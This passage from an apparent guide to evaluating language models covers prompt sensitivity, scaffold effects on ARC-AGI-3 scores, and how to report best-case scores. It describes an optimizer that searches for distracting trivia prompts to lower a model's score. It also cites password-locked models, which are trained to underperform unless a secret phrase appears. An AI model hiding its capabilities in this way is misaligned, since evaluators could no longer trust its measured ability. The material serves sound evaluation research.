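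Similar scores across prompts do not prove that the choice of prompt is unimportant, since a small test can miss a real difference. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) addresses this with an equivalence test. It gives eight models law-school admission questions under three conditions, from no system prompt to an expert persona with a prescribed method, and tests whether accuracy differs by less than two points.

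A quantile is also safer to report than the name of the best prompt. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, the prompt that ranked first most often typically did so in no more than 60% of repeated evaluations, even with 200 examples. For dangerous capabilities, a shared pool of prompts may miss one that a determined user would find, so the evaluator still needs to search separately for each model, with equal budgets.

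### Searching for a harmful prompt

An optimizer can also look for the worst prompt. Without restrictions this is trivial, because "Always answer 0" would ruin almost any score. Agrawal and colleagues therefore reversed GEPA's objective to favour lower scores, but required that the prompt contain everything needed for the task and not contradict it. They let the optimizer add irrelevant text such as trivia. They ran the search on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested the result on the 30 problems of AIME-2025, with five attempts at each.

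GPT-5 Mini got 76% right with the original prompt and 10% with the harmful one, which mentioned that honey never spoils, that the Nile is over 6,650 kilometres long and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. The same harmful text preceded every question, so it was not tailored to particular problems.

The drop is weak evidence about GPT-5 Mini's mathematical ability. Both prompts asked for the answer in a fixed format that contained the placeholder "<final answer>". With the trivia added, the model ended most responses with the placeholder instead of a number. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to distracting text combined with a strict format rule. A grader who also read the reasoning might have found many correct solutions.

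However, for a product that passes only the final line to another program, the failure is as serious as a wrong calculation. The result is also only an upper limit on the worst-case score, since a longer search might find a prompt that lowers the score further. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) also searches for distracting text, but it uses a tree search and adds the text to individual questions.

### The same model in two test setups

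Scaffolds can change scores as much as prompts can. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the model has to work out both the rules and the goal. The organisation behind it, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two scaffolds. The standard one lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

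| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold (%) | Cost | Provider adapter (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

The adapter raised the best score by 37 points and cut the cost. The score depended heavily on the reasoning setting with the standard scaffold, but hardly at all with the adapter.

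The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows a similar gap. It scored 100% with a provider adapter, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

The adapter preserves the model's own reasoning, whereas in the FAPO experiments on IFBench, added code corrected the answers itself. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in crediting the scaffold with the earlier model's result. The standard scaffold seems to have made the model lose much of its work between moves. OpenAI had found the same problem with an older model in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level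 on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations.

The standard scaffold is suited to comparing models, while the adapter better shows what a developer with access to OpenAI's features could obtain. Both scores are needed, because the 100% alone would hide how much depends on the setup and the 70.3% alone would understate what the model can do.

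### Lower bounds and failed searches

If a model scores 70% with some prompt, the best possible prompt must do at least as well. In symbols, if $\hat{p}$ is the prompt that the search returned and $S$ the true score, then

$$\max_p S(p) \ge S(\hat{p})$$

A best-case score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and further search can only raise it. But the evaluator can only estimate $S(\hat{p})$. In the train example from the beginning, the model solved 42 of 60 test problems (70%) with the optimized prompt. The standard error is about six points, so the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true score is at least about 60%.

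Repeated runs show the same uncertainty. In Mitra and Mahmud's tests, GPT-4o mini solved four of 30 AIME problems in one run and three in another with an identical prompt. It solved five with a limit of 16,000 tokens instead of 2,048.

The bound applies to the model's own ability only if the prompt does not supply that ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) counts a model as having a capability if the model shows it with some "reasonable" prompt. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French-English dictionary in the prompt is not.

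A failed search gives no matching upper bound. If an optimizer tries 300 independently written prompts and none works, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the prompts its proposer writes would work, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. This bound doesn't cover prompts the proposer would never write. Even if the proposer writes a particular working prompt once in 10,000 attempts, 300 attempts would miss it 97% of the time. Greenblatt and colleagues built an extreme case, password-locked models, which they trained to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a secret phrase.

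As with soft prompts, failure is stronger evidence when several varied searches find nothing and the same procedure works on a comparable task. Even then, a working prompt may exist that these searches did not find.

### What to report

Some evaluations look for the upper limit of a model's ability, and others measure ordinary use. A reader can tell which kind of score she is looking at only if the evaluator states how the prompt came about. For an optimized prompt, the essential details are:

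- Baseline: the seed prompt and a careful hand-written prompt, with their scores on the same test tasks.
- Optimizer: its name, version and settings, the proposer model, the feedback it received, and the full text of the final prompt.
- Budget: the number of candidates and rollouts, the cost, and any hours that people spent on the prompt.
- Splits: how many tasks served for training, validation and testing, and whether related tasks fell into different sets.
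- Seeds: how many times the whole search ran, and the result of each run.
- Spread: the median and a low and a high quantile over a described pool of prompts, with the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt shown separately.

The model's reasoning setting, token limit and scaffold belong in the report as well, since each can change the score more than the wording does. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), which proposes a minimum reporting standard for software engineering, also advises evaluators to repeat runs until the estimate reaches a precision they fixed in advance or the budget runs out, and to report the remaining uncertainty.

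For the train problems, an invented report could read: "The seed prompt solved 36 of 60 test problems. The optimized prompt solved 42 (70%, 95% interval 58% to 82%). One search tested three prompts on 100 validation problems, using 340 rollouts in total. We did not repeat the search or measure the spread over other prompts." The last sentence shows that 70% is a best-case score from a very small search and that the typical score is unknown.
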